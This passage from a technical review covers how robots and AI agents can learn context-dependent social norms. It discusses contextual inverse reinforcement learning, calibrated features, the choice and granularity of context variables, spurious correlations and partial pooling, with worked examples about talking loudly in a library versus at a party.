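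At each step, the algorithm takes one context and computes the best policy for it. If the agent is louder than the people in the library, the algorithm lowers the weight of loudness in the rows of W that describe the library. The loss is convex for this linear map, so the algorithm cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. It can make progress with one demonstration per context. The gap to the best loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

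A norm model can use the same map for costs, c(s, a, z) = zᵀ W φ(s, a). How much it shares across settings then depends on how z describes the context. If z is only a label, with a 1 for the current setting and zeros elsewhere, each row of W belongs to one setting and the model learns separate costs for each. If contexts have components in common, the model can predict norms for new combinations of them. In the theoretical analysis by Belogolovsky and colleagues, the components of z are shares that add up to 1, so each context is a known mixture of basic ones. With the earlier costs of 3.89 for loud talk in a library and −2.20 at a party, an event that is half library and half party has a cost of about 0.85, and the model predicts that 30 percent of visitors talk loudly. Whether that prediction is right for a party in a library is an empirical question.

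The linear form fails when a norm depends on a combination of context features. Suppose loud talk is a problem only in a dormitory at night. With one component for "dormitory" and another for "night", the model adds their effects, so it also raises the penalty for loud talk in a dormitory at noon and in a nightclub at midnight. Developers can add a component for the combination or replace the linear map with a neural network, but the neural network does not guarantee convexity.

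On a small grid, Belogolovsky and colleagues compared their method with treating the context as part of the state. The running time of their method stayed constant as the number of contexts grew, while that of the alternative increased. In a highway simulation, the context set the driver's priorities. For example, an ambulance may leave the road to save time, but a bus should avoid doing so. Their algorithms eventually matched the expert on contexts not in the training data.

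The third setting was the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a simulator built from hospital records. A network trained to copy the expert's actions directly from the state and the context was almost perfect on the patients it had trained on, but did badly on new ones until it had far more data. The method that learned a reward did about equally well on both groups, including when the true map was nonlinear and a neural network replaced W. This is good evidence for learning what people value before deciding how to act. But the simulator followed the method's own assumptions and its expert was always optimal, whereas people in a place like a library don't always act optimally or agree with each other.

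### Calibrated features

A learned map like W can change any weight in any context. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) makes the stronger assumption that a person's underlying preferences stay fixed and context only changes how much a feature matters. Someone who wants a kitchen robot to be careful wants this whether or not the stove is on, but the robot's distance from the stove only affects safety when the stove is on.

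Their model first passes each feature φᵢ through a learned function that depends on the context. The result is a calibrated feature, φᵢ′, with a value between 0 and 1. The reward is then a weighted sum with constant weights:

R(s) = Σᵢ θᵢ φᵢ′(φᵢ(s), s)

The calibrated feature has the same value at every distance from a cold stove, but lower values near a hot one. The equation has no separate z, because the network has to learn which parts of the state are context. In a norm model with a recorded context, the corresponding cost would be Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ′(φᵢ(s, a), z), and the network would not have to learn to identify the context.

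Choices alone cannot separate the two parts of the model. If people stay far from a hot stove, either they care a great deal about safety or the heat makes distance matter more, and only the product of the two affects what they do. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore ask about each feature separately. A contextual feature query shows a person two states and asks in which one the robot better respects a given feature. In one state the robot might hold an empty mug near a laptop, and in the other a full one. The person picks a state or calls them equal. The model treats the answers as noisy comparisons:

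P(first state) = e^φ′(s₁) / (e^φ′(s₁) + e^φ′(s₂))

Once the features are calibrated, a person's answers to ordinary queries about which state they prefer determine the weights θ. The same features can work with many sets of weights.

The researchers tested the method in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm moves an object over a table with a stove that can be hot or cold:

- a block that can be light or heavy
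- a cup that can be empty or full
- a utensil that can be blunt or sharp

Simulated people answered the queries. The comparison methods learned a shared representation from up to 50 different training preferences, without separating context from preference. Calibrated features matched their accuracy with a tenth as many preference queries. With 5 to 10 queries, accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher. In the block task, for example, accuracy after 5 queries was 80 percent instead of 65 percent when only the stove feature depended on context.

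These savings count only the preference queries at the end, after every method had already received 100 or 300 queries to train its representation. The largest gains also came from tests in which only one feature depended on context and the new method could use all its early queries on that feature. When all three features depended on context, the new method still gained between 3.9 and 9.8 points in every task at 5 to 10 queries. That range is probably a better guide to a social setting where nobody knows in advance which features the context affects.

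Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences about how far to keep a utensil from a person and its hand from a stove. They rated the resulting models on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rose from 12.3 with uncalibrated features to 19.4 after 25 queries, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100, so most of the improvement came from the first 25 queries. Six participants wanted sharper utensils kept farther from people, while the other six described five variants, such as a personal zone that no utensil may enter. One participant wanted the robot's hand to stay farther from a hotter stove unless it was holding a spatula. Such differences are fine in a personal robot, but building a norm model requires asking enough members of a community to find out what they expect of each other.

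The method needs features that people can understand, because people have to answer questions about them. It also chooses its queries at random, and in the simulations these rarely covered special cases such as a stove that is completely off. The learned features therefore did not become flat there, even though this case best illustrates the idea. The assumption of fixed preferences may also fail between communities. Two cities might differ in how much weight they give to a pedestrian's convenience, as well as in when it is at stake.

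### Comparing the designs

A rough count shows how much the designs differ in the data they need. Suppose a model has 10 features and 20 contexts, 5 numbers describe each context, and every cost is linear in the features. The table also includes a design that shares one cost and only rescales it. Kim and colleagues do this across tasks, learning a common constraint but scaling it differently for each task.

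| Design | Cost in context z | Numbers to learn | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate costs | w_z · φ | 20 × 10 = 200 | extreme costs where data is scarce |
| Mixture of 3 experts | Σₖ gₖ(z) (wₖ · φ) | 3 × 10 + 20 × 3 = 90 | a context that is not a blend of the others |
| Linear map from z | zᵀ W φ | 5 × 10 = 50 | norms that depend on a combination of components |
| One cost, rescaled | λ_z (w · φ) | 10 + 20 = 30 | acts rank in the same order everywhere |
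| Calibrated features, 2 of them contextual | Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ′(φᵢ, z) | 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 | context changes the preferences themselves |
| Pooled cost | w · φ | 10 | wrong in at least one context |

A list of rules would need an interval for every act in every context, so it belongs in the same group as the design with separate costs. A network with concatenated inputs has far more parameters than any design in the table, and how much it shares depends on its training.

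The experiments involve patients, robot arms and simulated roads, so they do not show which design works best for social norms. A sensible first choice depends on how many contexts there are and how much data each has. With a handful of contexts and thousands of demonstrations in each, separate costs are a strong choice because they require the fewest assumptions and are easy to inspect. With hundreds of settings, most of them rarely recorded, a map from descriptive components is a better starting point, and developers can add combinations where its predictions fail. Rescaling suits norms that vary only in strictness, such as how much space to leave in a queue, but it cannot represent preferences that reverse between contexts, such as avoiding loud talk in a library and preferring it at a party.

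### Observed contexts and hidden types

Some methods use a similar formula but have to infer the variable in it, such as the hidden demonstrator type, k, in the method of Qiao and colleagues. As Liu and colleagues describe that method, a function φ gives the probability that an act is safe, and the cost is −log φ. Mathematically, k could replace z. But a robot at the door of a library can read z from a map or a sign and apply the library's norms before it has seen anyone behave there. Nothing about the building shows which type the robot should imitate, because k describes the people who made the recordings.

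Inference is more useful for conditions that maps don't record. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the hidden context represents conditions such as the density and aggressiveness of traffic. It stays constant within an episode but changes between episodes in a pattern the algorithm tries to forecast. The designers specify only the goal of avoiding collisions, and the algorithm learns how the clearance around the car depends on the context. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated highway merge, where forecasts of the context set the minimum gap and the minimum time to collision. Both methods adapt a safety rule that people have chosen. They do not learn from demonstrations what people in a place expect, and a forecast does not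 help on the first visit to a new city.

In a third case, the norms are known but the boundaries between contexts are not. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) assumes a known set of contexts, each with a different priority order for the agent's objectives. It then uses a few expert demonstrations to determine which context each state belongs to. A hospital robot given the rule that quiet comes before speed in the quiet zone could use this method to work out where the zone begins.

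A cost can also depend on both observed and hidden variables, as in c(s, a, z, k). In the earlier example of a city whose recordings contain more impatient drivers, z would be the city and k the driver's temperament. The model could then separate the local norm from the drivers' impatience if both cities have some drivers of each type. If all the impatient drivers come from one city, either the norm or impatience could explain the recordings, and the researcher has to ask people there what they expect.

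## Choosing the context variables

The designs in the previous section take z as given, but someone has to choose its variables. A robot can record hundreds of facts about a place and time, such as the country, the day of the week and the color of the walls. Including them all would be a mistake, because each extra variable splits the demonstrations into smaller groups, and some variables will correlate with people's behavior in the recordings only by chance.

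### Three tests

A variable belongs in z if it passes three tests:

- dependence: given the state, the cost of some act still varies with the variable
- observability: the agent can observe the variable when it acts
- stability: the dependence holds at later dates and under other recording conditions

Cost depends on context if c(s, a, z) differs from c(s, a, z′) for some state s, act a and pair of contexts z and z′. Researchers can't observe costs directly, so they check people's ratings or choices instead. For choices, they test whether P(a | s, z) differs from P(a | s). This test can mislead them when the context changes what people want. For example, people drink more water in a gym than in an office because exercise makes them thirsty, though drinking water is allowed in both.

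The phrase "given the state" excludes variables that repeat what the sensors already register, such as a rain label in a car that measures its tires' grip on the road.

Context variables must be observable to the robot, which excludes facts that only other people have. A booking calendar may show that a hall is hosting a memorial service, but a robot without the calendar can't use that fact. Leaving out such a fact also causes learning errors if the demonstrators acted on it. In a counterexample in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), an expert goes left in one hidden context and right in the other, where the less attractive destination leads to a further reward. An algorithm that averages over the contexts ranks the two destinations by how often the expert visited them, so it fails to recognize the expert's favorite if that destination received half of the visits or fewer.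 The paper's solution is to infer the context from the expert's behavior. A robot at the door of the hall could look for dark clothes and flowers, or ask someone whether a service is taking place.

### Measuring dependence

Researchers can use ratings to split the variation in people's judgments into components. Suppose people rate from 0 to 9 how appropriate three acts are in two settings, with the following average ratings (the numbers are invented).

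| | Library | Party | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud talk | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Quiet talk | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Reading | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Mean | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The squared distances of the six ratings from the overall mean of 6 add up to 54. That total has three parts.

| Component | Calculation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 × (2² + 1² + 1²) | 12 | 22% |
| Setting | 3 × (1² + 1²) | 6 | 11% |
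| Act × setting | 54 − 12 − 6 | 36 | 67% |

The setting component captures how much more permissive the party is on average. The act × setting interaction allows an act to be the best choice in one place and the worst in the other, as reading is here. Only the interaction can change how an agent ranks the three acts, but the setting component still matters if the agent could also do nothing or has a limit on total cost.

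For recorded choices, the corresponding measure is information gain, the amount by which knowing z makes an act easier to predict. If a share p of visitors talk loudly, the uncertainty about one visitor, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the earlier example, 2 percent of library visitors and 90 percent of party guests talk loudly. The uncertainty about whether someone talks loudly is 0.995 bits for the pooled visits, but only 0.141 bits in the library and 0.469 bits at the party, an average of 0.305. Knowing the setting therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.69 of the 0.995 bits per visit. To test dependence given the state, the researcher does the same calculation within each state and averages the results.

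This is straightforward when the state takes only a few discrete values, but speeds and distances are continuous. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that in the continuous case, any test that keeps its rate of false alarms below a chosen level for every possible distribution has no power to detect a real dependence. Researchers therefore need further assumptions, such as that behavior changes smoothly with the state. Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions are easy to judge. In the library example, a researcher would use the state to predict how loudly someone talks and whether the place is a library, then check whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. If people in libraries tend to be quieter than the state predicts, the label adds information that the state lacks.

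### Candidates from theory

Measurement needs a list of candidates, and theories of social life can supply one. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) names three dimensions: the features of the immediate situation, the identities and roles of the people in it, and the wider culture. A much longer list comes from Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, a collection of about 155,000 norms. Their taxonomy, SCENE, follows the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described people in everyday life as actors who perform roles for an audience. It contains:

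- 129 settings, such as a bus or an elevator
- 404 conditions of the environment, such as the time of day, a holiday, the noise level, the weather or the country
- 928 roles, such as customer or waiter
- 578 attributes of a person, such as an age bracket or a religion
- other behaviors that the person is engaged in at the time

Ziems and colleagues use "constraints" to mean these conditions, not limits on cost. Only the settings and the environment are candidates for z, because roles and attributes describe people.

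NormBank's annotators receive a setting and a behavior, then describe circumstances in which the behavior would be expected, others in which it would be okay, and others in which it would be unexpected. Many earlier datasets instead start with a situation and record which behavior is acceptable in it. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, could be unexpected when the person is the dentist or a patient who is checking in. Annotators choose conditions from menus, can add their own, and combine them with "and" and "or". This produces pairs of contexts in which the same act gets opposite judgments, the kind of evidence that the dependence test requires.

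Some of these norms depend on a combination of conditions. A waiter may drink soda, and people may usually drink soda while they work, but a waiter who is serving customers may not. A model that adds up a separate effect for each condition, like the linear map in the previous section, would get this wrong.

NormBank is more useful for finding candidate variables than for judging their importance. If an annotator thinks of one situation in which a holiday reverses a judgment, that shows holidays can matter, but not how often they do. The number of norms that mention a condition doesn't show this either, because annotators received a bonus for every condition they added. They used attributes and roles the most. About a quarter of the norms involve a country or an identity attribute such as gender, race or religion, so copying the whole taxonomy into a model would give it protected attributes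 as direct inputs.

The annotators were also English speakers living in the United States in 2022. When other people checked a sample of the annotations, they judged only 55 percent of the situations fully correct. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what annotators know. One annotator marked honoring ancestors as normal for Cambodians at the Cambodian New Year, and another, who apparently didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. An error rate this high is tolerable in a list of hypotheses, but would be a serious problem in training data for a robot.

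### Candidates from ratings

The alternative is to have people rate every act in every setting and measure how much the setting matters. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard (1974) asked 52 undergraduates to rate the appropriateness of 15 behaviors in each of 15 situations. The behavior, the situation and the interaction between them each explained a substantial share of the variance in ratings. They called the differences among situations "situational constraint", with fewer behaviors being appropriate in a highly constraining situation.

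Differences among raters mattered much less, which is encouraging for learning one norm per setting. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) repeated the study with 555 Americans and 37 behaviors. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tests language models on a dataset of the same design. Average ratings of the behaviors correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 between men and women, older and younger people, people with and without a degree, and liberals and conservatives. But these ratings were averaged over all 15 situations, so two groups could agree that shouting is generally worse than eating and still disagree about shouting at a football game.

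How much the setting explains in a grid like this depends on the situations chosen, and it will explain more if they include a funeral and a party than if they are two kinds of office. Participants also have to imagine the situations. For *Vocal display rules in everyday life*, Kamiloğlu (2026) instead sent 142 adults three surveys a day for a week, asking which sounds, such as laughs, sighs and screams, they had just heard or made, and how appropriate most people would find them there. The kind of sound explained 16.1 percent of the variance, location 2.7 percent and the person's company 1.7 percent. The interactions of location and company with the kind of sound explained another 3.0 and 3.4 percent, respectively.

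These shares probably understate the role of location. People rated only sounds that had occurred, and screams are rare in libraries. Kamiloğlu also merged 12 kinds of location into 4, which put libraries in the same category as cafés and gyms.

Seven characteristics that participants rated for themselves, including how formal and how unequal in power the situation was, together explained 7.2 percent, more than location did. They do well on dependence but badly on observability, because a robot can look up that it is in an office but has to infer that a meeting is formal, perhaps from the clothes and seating. The behavior may also partly cause the rating, since a room full of laughter feels less formal.

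The same data show why ratings are a useful check on demonstrations. Participants reported sighs in 47 percent of surveys at work or school and 31 percent at home, yet rated sighs as more appropriate at home. People presumably sigh more at work because they have more reason to, but a model that learned from behavior alone would conclude that sighing is more appropriate there.

### Setting and country

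Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies for the Global Study of Everyday Norms, the largest study of this kind, and reported the results in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Participants rated 15 behaviors, such as singing, flirting and eating, in 10 situations, including a library, a funeral and a job interview. Some also chose whether a person who disapproved of the behavior would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense.

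For each of these concerns, the researchers calculated situational dependence, the share of variance that the behavior alone does not explain. In the invented table above, that share would be 78 percent, the sum of the setting component and the interaction.

| Concern | Situational dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulgarity | 9% | kissing in a job interview |
| Inconsiderateness | 60% | laughing out loud in a library |
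| Lack of sense | 79% | reading a newspaper at the movies |

People who find cursing vulgar find it vulgar nearly everywhere, whereas laughter is inconsiderate only where it disturbs someone. A norm model could use one penalty for vulgarity across all settings and let the penalties for inconsiderateness and lack of sense depend on the setting. The percentages describe why people disapproved, not how appropriate they rated the behavior, but the two are closely related. Across the 150 combinations of behavior and situation, concerns about inconsiderateness and lack of sense correlated at −0.95 with how appropriate a behavior was in a situation, relative to that behavior's average.

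Societies mostly ranked the 150 combinations in the same order of appropriateness, and they also agreed on the reasons. When Eriksson and colleagues divided the societies into a more and a less individualistic half, the halves' scores correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. The researchers conclude that norms vary "far more across situations than across societies".

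For everyday etiquette, then, setting should go into z before country. A robot that knows it is in a library but not which country will make fewer mistakes than one that knows only the country. Country is still useful, because societies that put care and liberty above loyalty and purity were more permissive overall and more tolerant of vulgar behavior, but less tolerant of inconsiderate behavior. The fitted model implies a gap in overall permissiveness of about 0.9 points on the six-point scale between the extremes, Ethiopia and Sweden.

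Because these differences follow a pattern, a model can represent them with few numbers. Separate norms for 90 societies and 150 combinations would take 13,500 numbers. A model could instead use the same three concern scores for each combination in every society, which takes 450 numbers, and give each society a general level of permissiveness and a weight for each concern, which takes another 360, for a total of 810. But it would miss any local norm that these concerns don't explain.

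This result may not hold for all norms. The 15 behaviors are ordinary things that people do almost everywhere, and none is a convention like driving on the left, which depends almost entirely on the country. The study left out hierarchical settings, where authority and loyalty probably matter more. The participants were convenience samples with an average age of 27, and more than half were students, who may be more alike across countries than their parents are. The section on demographic groups covers a separate problem, the use of country as a stand-in for culture.

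*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven language models on NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of 2,615 etiquette stories from 75 countries. Each model was given a story with a specific rule, with a country and an abstract value, or with a country alone. The tests separately measured whether the model could recognize that a norm applies to an act and whether it could judge if the act conforms to that norm. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score for conformity fell from 0.88 with the rule to 0.53 with only the country, and the score for applicability fell from 0.63 to 0.05. The drop in applicability is largely due to the benchmark's design, because the country-only prompt withholds the rule whose relevance the model must judge. Still, a norm model whose only context variable is the country has a similar limitation. It may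 have a fair idea of what people there consider polite, but it can't determine from the country alone which norm applies in a particular situation.

The Global Study also examined how stable norms are over time. Twelve of its behaviors and all ten of its situations came from a survey in 2000 to 2003, which allowed a comparison in 22 societies. The global pattern had barely changed. The largest average shifts on the six-point scale were for crying, which became 0.56 points more acceptable, and listening to music on headphones, which rose by 0.48. Flirting became 0.34 points less acceptable and arguing 0.31. Two dates are too few to show whether these changes were gradual or sudden. At this pace, a model of such norms would need new ratings every few years rather than every few weeks.

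### Spurious context

A context variable is spurious if it predicts behavior in the training data only because of how researchers collected the data. Suppose a researcher records 500 library visits, mostly in the evening, and 500 party visits, mostly in the afternoon. People behave as in the earlier example, regardless of the hour.

| Setting | Hour | Visits | Loud visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | evening | 450 | 9 |
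| Library | afternoon | 50 | 1 |
| Party | evening | 50 | 45 |
| Party | afternoon | 450 | 405 |

If z contains only the hour, there appears to be a strong norm against loud talk in the evening. People talk loudly on 11 percent of evening visits and 81 percent of afternoon visits, so the model learns a cost of 2.11 for loud talk in the evening and −1.46 in the afternoon. A robot with this model would usually whisper at an evening party and talk loudly in a library in the afternoon.

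The researcher has to condition on both variables to find the error, because each one improves the model when measured alone. The hour gains 0.40 bits per visit and the setting gains 0.69. Adding the hour to a model that already has the setting gains nothing, but adding the setting to a model that has the hour gains 0.29 bits. This comparison depends entirely on the 50 library visits in the afternoon and the 50 party visits in the evening. Without them, setting and hour would be interchangeable in the data, and no statistical method could determine which one people respond to.

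Including the right variable doesn't guarantee that a neural network will rely on it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of simulated robot runs, where the better run always had a blue background and the worse one a gray background. When they swapped the colors, a standard model chose the better run only 23 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected by chance. Adding a second task with the opposite color scheme raised this to just 37 percent, possibly because the model learned a separate color rule for each task.

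Their own method also uses a stated reason for each preference, such as a firm grasp. It splits the model's internal representation of a run into a part that matches the reason and a part that doesn't, and trains the matching part to account for the preference. One version chose correctly 79 percent of the time after the swap. In a related test with colored cubes, the method reached 78 percent with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, compared with 54 percent for a standard model without reasons. These reasons came from a simulator with access to the true reward, so people's reasons would probably help less. But asking for a reason takes little effort, and a visitor who answers "people are trying to read" has made clear that the preference depends on the setting rather than the hour.

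Rebalancing the data can also help. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that pulls a book from a shelf in one of two ways, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. In the training data, each way of pulling occurred more often with a certain background color. A method that traced failures to particular demonstrations identified the ones that linked the white background to a horizontal pull, and after the data was rebalanced, the robot succeeded 84 percent of the time. A method that compared failed runs with successful ones wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause. In the library example, a researcher could give the rare afternoon visits more weight, but recording more of them would be better, because one unusual reader among 50 would then have less influence.

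The hour can be a valid context variable, since dormitories have quiet hours and residents tolerate less noise on their streets at night. Developers can keep it if it still improves predictions within a single kind of setting, including in recordings that a different team made on a different schedule. They still need this check when they use calibrated features, which learn what counts as context, because these features could learn a coincidence as easily as a norm.

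### Granularity

Even a suitable variable can be too coarse or too fine. Location could mean the country, city, block, building or room, and adding the hour divides it further. Coarse contexts mix different norms, as pooling does, while fine ones contain too little data. Suppose 10 percent of visitors to every room talk loudly, and a researcher has 10,000 recorded visits spread evenly over 20 cities, with 10 blocks in each city, 2 buildings on each block and 5 rooms in each building. Each room then has only 5 visits, too few to estimate that rate reliably.

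| Context | Number of contexts | Visits in each | Chance that no visit is loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 1 | 10,000 | 0% |
| City | 20 | 500 | 0% |
| Block | 200 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Building | 400 | 25 | 7% |
| Room | 2,000 | 5 | 59% |
| Room and hour | 48,000 | 0.2 | 98% |

A model with separate penalties for each room would treat loud talk as absolutely banned in most rooms, although the norm is the same in all of them.

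A finer level is worth adding if it improves predictions enough. The Akaike information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, requires each extra parameter to raise the log-likelihood by at least 1. Going from buildings to rooms adds 1,600 parameters for a single act, so it must raise the log-likelihood by an average of 0.16 per visit. In the library and party example, knowing the setting raised it by 0.48 per visit. Going to rooms would meet the requirement if each building had a silent reading room next to a cafeteria, but not if all its rooms were offices.

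Grouping places by kind often works better than grouping them by address. The 2,000 rooms might belong to only 10 kinds, such as reading rooms and kitchens, which would give each kind an average of 1,000 visits. The model could then handle a reading room in a city with no recorded visits. Ratings can help define the kinds. In *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, Price grouped situations by which behaviors people considered appropriate in them and found four distinct clusters. This method merges places with similar norms, even if they look different. However, clusters based on one set of behaviors may not suit another. A library and a cinema might belong together for loud talk but not for eating.

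The right level therefore depends on the norm. The country, or sometimes the region, determines which side of the road to drive on, while the acceptable volume of a conversation may depend on the room. Clock hours are usually a poor unit of time because norms depend on whether quiet hours have begun or a service is under way, and those times differ from place to place. Precise coordinates also make it easier for residents' protected attributes to enter the model, as in the earlier neighborhood example.

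## Learning norms for contexts with little data

Even when researchers choose context variables carefully, most contexts have too few demonstrations to estimate their norms separately. With ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether it is night or whether children are present, 5,000 demonstrations average only about five for each of the 1,024 combinations, or cells. If 80 percent of people in a context silence their phones, an estimate of that share from five demonstrations has a standard error of 0.18.

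Real data is also uneven. Suppose each of the ten conditions holds in 20 percent of the demonstrations, independently of the others. The 56 cells in which at most two conditions hold contain about two thirds of the data, while about 530 cells are empty. Doubling the data would still leave about 420 empty. Most contexts are therefore sparse, meaning that they have too few demonstrations to estimate their norms from their own data alone.

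### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates a context's norm from its own data and from other contexts, weighted by how much data it has. Let m be the average over all contexts, and let the true means of the contexts spread around m with standard deviation t. Within a context, single demonstrations vary around the true mean with standard deviation s. A context with n demonstrations has a local mean ȳ, and the estimate is

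w ȳ + (1 − w) m

The local mean is off by chance, with variance s²/n. The global mean is off because contexts differ, with variance t². The expected squared error of the combination is therefore

w² s²/n + (1 − w)² t²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

Suppose that on average 80 percent of people silence their phones in a venue, so m = 0.8, and that t = 0.1 and s = 0.4. In one café, only half of the recorded visitors did so. For different numbers of recorded visitors, the table shows the estimate for the café and the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) over many such contexts.

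| Demonstrations | Weight on local data | Estimate | Typical error | Typical error of local data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | no estimate |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With four visitors, partial pooling has less than half the error of using the local data alone, but it is barely better than assuming 0.8 everywhere. The local data gets half the weight when n = s²/t², which is 16 here, so knowing about the other venues counts as much as 16 local demonstrations.

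In practice, researchers estimate m, t and s from the same data as the context means. If the contexts are nearly identical, t is close to zero and every estimate is close to m. If they differ widely, t is large and each estimate depends mostly on its own context's data.

Gelman and Hill's textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models* applies this formula to measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses across 85 Minnesota counties. Without pooling, Lac Qui Parle has the highest county average, based on only two measurements. Small samples produce extreme averages, so a list of the most extreme counties, or the strictest venues, will include many that just have little data. In this dataset, data from the other counties carry about as much weight in a county's estimate as five measurements from that county.

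Gelman (2005), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, tested partial pooling by predicting each house's radon level from the remaining data. Separate estimates for each county had a typical error of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale, worse than the 0.84 from ignoring counties. Partial pooling had an error of 0.79, a modest gain that required no new measurements.

### Contexts that are not exchangeable

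The formula assumes that contexts are exchangeable, meaning that before looking at the data, the researcher has no reason to expect a higher mean in one context than in another. This is reasonable for twenty similar cafés, but not for a set of contexts that includes both cafés and a funeral.

Suppose 99 percent of people silence their phones at funerals, and a researcher has recorded only four mourners, all of whom did. Partial pooling estimates the rate as 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. In the logit choice model from the earlier library example, the penalty for leaving a ringer on is then 1.7, instead of the 4.6 that the true rate would give. The researcher would need to record 48 mourners in total, all with silent phones, to raise the estimate to 0.95.

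Researchers can check whether a context fits the assumption by comparing its local mean with the spread the model expects, √(t² + s²/n). After 64 visitors, the café's mean of 0.5 is 2.7 of these standard deviations below the global mean, which would happen in fewer than one context in a hundred, so the café may be a different kind of place from the other venues. The mean for the four mourners is only 0.9 standard deviations above the global mean, so the check does not flag the funeral. The check has little power when n is small, which is also when pooling has the most influence, so someone has to know in advance that a funeral is different.

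Contexts with little data may also differ systematically from common ones. In the radon data, counties with more measurements tended to have lower radon levels, which Gelman and Hill take as a sign that sample size is correlated with something relevant about the county. In norm data, ceremonies are rarer than visits to shops and cafés and probably have stricter norms. If so, relying on the global average would make a robot too lenient in many of the contexts where it has the least data.

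### Trees of contexts and group-level predictors

One remedy is to arrange contexts in a tree and pull the estimate for each context toward the average for its branch. Suppose funerals belong to a branch for ceremonies, where 96 percent of people silence their phones on average and the spread between kinds of ceremony is 0.03. With the same four mourners, the estimate for funerals becomes 0.96 instead of 0.84. The branch average is also an estimate, and the model pulls it toward the average for all venues if there are few recordings of ceremonies.

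The branches should usually be kinds of place rather than addresses, as in the earlier example of reading rooms and kitchens. Some contexts belong to two groups. A reading room in Boston, for example, belongs with other reading rooms and with other places in Boston. The model can then add two adjustments, one for the kind of place and one for the city, and pool each separately.

This also lets the model predict all 1,024 cells from 56 numbers (one overall level, ten effects of single variables and 45 effects of pairs), so 5,000 demonstrations provide about 89 per number. The model can still give each cell its own deviation from this prediction, but it pulls that deviation toward zero unless the cell has enough data to support it.

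A group-level predictor replaces the single average m with a prediction from something the researcher knows about the context:

mⱼ = a + b uⱼ

Here uⱼ describes context j, and the model learns a and b from all contexts. For norms, u could be how solemn people say an occasion is. Gelman uses the amount of uranium in a county's soil, because radon comes from uranium. When he left out whole counties and predicted their average radon levels, the typical error was 0.40 with this model and 0.50 with complete pooling. For a context with no data, w is zero, so only u distinguishes its estimate from the average.

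A variable can be a useful predictor without being a cause. Gelman found that counties where more houses have basements had lower baseline radon levels, even though a basement raises the radon level in a house. He thinks the share of basements is a proxy for something else, such as soil type. He warns that if the data were about income and ethnic minorities, people could easily mistake such a pattern for a real effect of the group. The section on demographic groups covers this risk for models that pool neighborhoods by census similarity.

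### Priors for learned costs

The share of people who silence their phones is a single number that a researcher can count, but a cost function may have thousands of parameters that an algorithm has to infer from behavior. Partial pooling still works if a prior, which is a distribution over these parameters, replaces m and t. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) presents an early version of this approach for rewards, using a hierarchical model of a population of demonstrators or tasks.

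Meta-learning methods look for a starting point from which a model can learn a new task quickly. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the demonstrations of each training task in two. The algorithm adjusts the shared parameters θ to fit one part, then measures how well the adjusted parameters φ explain the other:

φ = θ − α ∇L_train(θ), with θ chosen to minimize the sum of L_test(φ) over all tasks

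L is the error in explaining the demonstrations and α is the step size. In the café example, the loss is the squared error ½(φ − 0.5)² and φ starts at 0.8. One step of size 0.2 gives 0.74, the same estimate as partial pooling with four visitors. A second step gives 0.69, so the number of steps controls how much the local data counts. Xu and colleagues note that the correspondence is only a coarse approximation for a deep neural network.

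They tested the method in simulated homes, where an agent had to reach a place or carry an object to another room. After training on 1,004 tasks, the agent received five demonstrations of each new one. In familiar homes, it succeeded in 77.3 percent of new tasks, compared with 65.4 percent when it learned each task from scratch. Starting from a reward trained to fit all the training tasks on average was worse than learning from scratch, with 60.8 percent success. An average is a poor starting point when tasks conflict, so norm models that simply pretrain on every setting may have the same problem. In a separate test on simple maps, learning from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations.

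Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, learn priors for both the reward and the cost. When the algorithm fits the cost parameters η for a new task, it adds a penalty for moving away from the shared parameters ω:

(ρ/2) ‖η − ω‖²

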